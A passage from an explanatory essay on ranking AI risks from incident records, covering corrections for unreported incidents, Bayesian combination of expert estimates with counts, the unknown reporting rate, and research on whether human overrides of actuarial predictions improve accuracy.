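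Medical researchers have used the method to correct comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those who had deployed and 0.38 for those who hadn't. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7, because a larger share of cases had gone unrecorded among those who had deployed.

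But the size of the correction depended heavily on the method. The study's estimate for deployed personnel was 53 cases, while five other methods gave between 40 and 45. The recorded rate implies about 40 known cases, so the lowest estimate adds almost none.

Estimating the number of missing events leaves their severity unknown. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) therefore estimates both the number of unreported incidents and the deaths in them. An AI risk ranking would similarly need to estimate the harm from unreported incidents, because scams that never reach the news may involve smaller losses than those that do.

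### Combining counts with expert estimates

Suppose experts expect a certain kind of serious failure about twice a year but aren't very sure. A *gamma distribution* can express this belief with two numbers, a and b. The expected rate is a/b, and b measures how confident the experts are. With a = 2 and b = 1, they are about as confident as if they had seen two failures in one year of perfect records.

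Now suppose the incident records contain n failures over an exposure of E years, and each failure had a probability q of being recorded. If failures happen independently at a steady rate λ, the number recorded follows a *Poisson distribution* with an average of λqE. Bayes' rule combines the two sources by multiplying them:

Experts: λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

Records: λ^n × e^(−qEλ)

Combined: λ^(a + n − 1) × e^(−(b + qE)λ)

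(These leave out constants that don't affect the answer.) The combined expression is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + qE in place of b. The new estimate of the yearly rate is therefore

(a + n) / (b + qE)

If the records show three failures in five years, and all failures get recorded, the estimate is (2 + 3) / (1 + 5) = 0.83 a year. If only one in five failures gets recorded, the estimate is (2 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 a year.

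The estimate is a weighted average of the experts' rate, a/b, and the corrected rate from the records, n/(qE). The weight on the records is qE / (b + qE).

| Share of failures recorded (q) | Rate from records alone | Weight on records | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 83% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 3 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 30 | 9% | 4.5 |

When reporting is poor, each recorded failure stands for more unrecorded ones, so the rate estimated from the records rises. The records are also less informative, so the expert estimates get more weight. OWASP gave every incident count the same 25% weight, but here the weight depends on how complete the records are for that risk.

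The formula also gives sensible results when no failures have been recorded. Five years without a recorded failure would lower the experts' estimate from 2 a year to 0.33 if all failures are recorded, but only to 1.8 if 2% are.

The prior can come from data on similar cases instead of from experts. The runway study uses *shrinkage*, which pulls uncertain rates toward the group's typical rate. Without it, an airport with little traffic would look very dangerous after one unlucky incursion. Researchers could do the same for a new AI product by starting from the rate for similar products.

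When experts supply the prior, their overconfidence can outweigh the data. Experts who expect two failures a year but hold that view ten times as firmly would have a = 20 and b = 10. After the same three failures in five years of complete records, the estimate would be about 1.5 a year instead of 0.83. Calibration questions could help show whether the experts' accuracy justifies such a large b. The organizers should also ask for the prior before showing the experts the incident records, so that the same failures don't count twice.

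### What if nobody knows the reporting probability?

We can't work out q, the fraction of incidents that get recorded, from the incident count alone. Three recorded failures in five years fit a true rate of 0.6 a year with complete reporting and a true rate of 3 a year with one in five recorded equally well. More years of records wouldn't help, because they only improve the estimate of the true rate multiplied by q.

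An estimate of q has to come from a source outside the database, such as a survey or an audit. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organization. That implies about 20 victims for every complaint. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. If the same ratio held, there would be roughly 1.24 million victims.

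However, only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, which would mean fewer than 100,000 victims. Both calculations use the same reporting rate, but they differ by a factor of 14 because nobody knows how many of the scams involved AI. The surveys also predate modern deepfakes, and complaining to the FBI is not the same as appearing in an incident database.

Where there is no survey or audit, experts must also estimate q. If they put it between 10% and 50%, the combined rate in the example could range from 3.3 a year down to 1.4. Experts have then supplied both the prior and the correction to the data, so the calculation contains more judgment than it appears to. Someone who already thinks a risk is underrated may be tempted to choose a low q, which raises the estimate. It would be safer to get q from different people, such as investigators who know how cases come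 to light, and to publish results for several values of q.

### Should people adjust the result?

Somebody will probably want to change a ranking produced by a formula. Psychologists and criminologists have studied such changes in predictions of violence and reoffending, where the main alternative to an actuarial tool is *structured professional judgment*. An assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, then decides on the overall risk without adding up a score. The HCR-20, for example, lists 20 factors for violence. A panel assessing AI risks would do something similar if it rated each risk's probability, number of victims and loss per victim, then ranked the risks by overall impression.

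The structure seems to help, but a fixed rule may do better. A 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon covered 118 samples of people convicted of sexual offenses. Actuarial tools predicted reoffending most accurately, followed by structured professional judgment and then unstructured judgment. In the few studies that let evaluators adjust an actuarial score, the adjustments made it less accurate.

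For violence in general, the difference is less clear. In 2010, Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid found that nine assessment tools, including the HCR-20 and actuarial ones, predicted violence about equally well. This is limited support for judgment, because researchers often add up the HCR-20's ratings, which turns it into a formula.

Goldberg's psychologists did worse than his rule even when they could see its answers. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a similar experiment. Researchers asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them that the player whose team had finished higher had won 70% of the time. On average, both people who knew a lot about baseball and those who didn't did worse than the rule. The knowledgeable group did worse than the other, apparently because they followed the rule less often.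 Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this in only a few settings.

Their parole example is more about judgment than overrides, but it shows that experienced interviewers may add little. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with any kind of failure, while a formula using three facts about the prisoner had a correlation of 0.22. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers, because the board kept about 15% of prisoners locked up and nobody could check whether they would have failed.

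Dawes also tested whether a strict cutoff would exclude good applicants to a graduate program. He told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above a minimum score, but secretly included some below it who had other strengths. The committee rated none of these lower-scoring applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every weak applicant with some special strength, there was a stronger applicant with a comparable one. The test shows that the committee wouldn't have chosen the applicants below the cutoff, not that they would have done badly in the program.

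The evidence is more favorable to human judgment when people have information the formula lacks, as AI experts often do. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch studied business forecasts in which managers had extra information, and recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight, which uses the manager's knowledge but keeps the final step mechanical. In intensive care, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but a later version did better than such judgments.

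None of these studies involved AI risks, so their results may not carry over exactly. They still suggest some practical rules for organizations that want to allow exceptions for rare, decisive facts, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Anyone who overrides a ranking should write down the reason before the outcome is known. The reason should identify a specific fact and explain why the formula misses it, not just say that a risk feels more serious. For example, a valid reason might be that the database excludes attacks that companies settle privately. This is a claim about q, so the organization should change q and recalculate. It should then make the same change for every other risk with the same gap, which makes it harder to correct only the results somebody dislikes.

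Organizations should also limit how often people can override a result and how far they can move it. A panel might allow two changes per ranking, each of no more than three places. The right limits are a matter of judgment, but without any, overrides could leave the formula with little effect on the final list.

Finally, organizations should keep the original forecast alongside the expert's revision and score both later. Suppose a formula gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and an expert raises each to 30%. A common way to score both forecasts is to take the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

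| Events that happen | Formula's total error | Expert's total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 2 of 10 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 3 of 10 | 2.50 | 2.10 |

The overrides improve the forecasts only if at least three of the ten events happen. Ten cases are too few to judge an expert with much confidence, so an organization would have to track the results for several years or pool those of many experts. If overrides made for one kind of reason keep improving the forecasts, the organization can add that reason to the formula.
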